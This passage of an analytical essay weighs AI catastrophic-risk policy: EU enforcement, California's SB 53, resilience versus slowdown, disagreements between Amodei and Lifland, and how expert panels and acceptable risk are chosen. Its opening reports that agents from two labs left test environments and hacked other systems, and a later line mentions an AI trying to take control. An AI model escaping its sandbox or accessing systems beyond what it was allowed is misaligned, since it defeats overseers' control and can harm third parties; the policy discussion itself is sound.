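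The EU's powers may soon get their first test. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps this month, after both disclosed that their agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, and therefore such tests. If they are right, those powers would not cover some of the most informative incidents.

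American states have concentrated on disclosure. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers. Its successor, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to report serious incidents and publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The law counts an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people as a catastrophe, so people who doubt that AI will cause extinction can still support it. A White House proposal for a national framework that would override state AI laws was still pending in July, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

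### Resilience and the costs of delay

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should build resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, rather than control who may develop powerful AI. They expect AI to spread gradually through the economy, which would leave time to adapt. Their recommendations include better defenses against cyberattacks, incident reporting and more technical expertise in government. They warn that restricting AI to a few developers would concentrate power and make society more fragile, since one failure could then affect everyone.

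Bengio and colleagues give some support to this last point, noting that a small number of models already underlie services in health care, finance and education, so a fault in one can spread widely. They also expect safeguards to fail sometimes, which makes resilience useful on either side's view. But resilience helps mainly with disasters people can recover from. It would not help after human extinction, though better-defended computer networks might slow an AI system trying to take control.

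Even a successful halt would delay AI's benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose AI would eventually prevent 10 million deaths a year and a halt delays this by one year. Counting only people alive today, the halt must lower the probability of extinction by about 0.12 percentage points to save as many lives as are lost to the delay. If every existential catastrophe meant extinction, the skeptic would support the halt only if it removed the entire risk, while the worried expert, who estimates a much higher risk, would need it to remove less than 1 percent.

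Control over the pace of AI is also a form of power. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed a general slowdown, which could protect that lead.

Governments can also misuse the power to slow development. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that officials who have this power would use it even though the skeptic is right. The option in the earlier example would then be worth about 7 units instead of 10. Published triggers, time limits and court review could recover some of this loss.

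### What if the high estimates are right?

Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks Amodei's measures are far too weak. His group projects that the proposed waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Delaying a large training run by six weeks while other research continued would gain only two or three days. These are medians of very uncertain projections, but they show how little a delay achieves when it affects only one part of the process.

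He believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and the US lead over China is much shorter than that. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China. *Team Human*, a campaign that Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *AISN #83*, also demands an international agreement to slow AI.

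Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. An agreement could reduce this danger, but inspectors would have to verify it, and inspections could expose commercial or military secrets. Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. If one or two years of research are enough, a moderate slowdown could remove much of the risk of catastrophe. If it takes many more years, most of the worried expert's 20 percent risk could remain even if the minister adopts every measure that both experts accept.

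### Who chooses the experts and the acceptable risk?

The advice a government gets can depend largely on which advisers it chooses. Judging by the surveys, a panel of safety leaders would probably report a risk about five times as high as a panel of ordinary AI researchers would. The *International AI Safety Report* limits this problem with an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations. But its writers had full control of the text, and their chair, Bengio, is himself worried about extinction. A minister setting up a national panel could let each side nominate half the members and could publish their estimates separately.

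Who audits the companies matters just as much. Under the White House accord, the companies hire their own auditors, who may be lenient to avoid losing a client. A public body could choose the auditors and charge the companies for the audits.

Experts can estimate a risk, but they have no special authority over how much of it other people should accept. Christiano's statement that the industry is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level combines an estimate with a judgment about what is acceptable. A yearly chance of reactor damage of 1 in 10,000 reassured the US nuclear regulator about earthquakes. Christiano's 4 percent for the next year is 400 times that. The skeptic's 0.12 percent, spread evenly over the rest of the century, comes to less than 1 in 60,000 a year, which would meet the regulator's standard. But few people would accept the same odds for a catastrophe affecting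 everyone on Earth as for damage to one reactor.

Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies that Narayanan and Kapoor's principle, which bars restrictions based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject, would invalidate a great many existing laws. Legislatures regularly decide which uncertain risks the public must bear, and voters can remove them if they decide badly. Tokson weakens his case by overstating the AI Impacts results, saying that most AI experts put the risk of extinction or something similar at 10 percent or more, but his reply to the principle does not depend on that number.

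In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), officials ask the leading AI labs to start negotiating now on a pacing framework that outsiders can verify, because AI may advance faster than governments can act. That might save time, but companies that profit from taking the risk would be the first to decide how much of it is acceptable. People outside the US would have even less say, although a catastrophe would affect them too.
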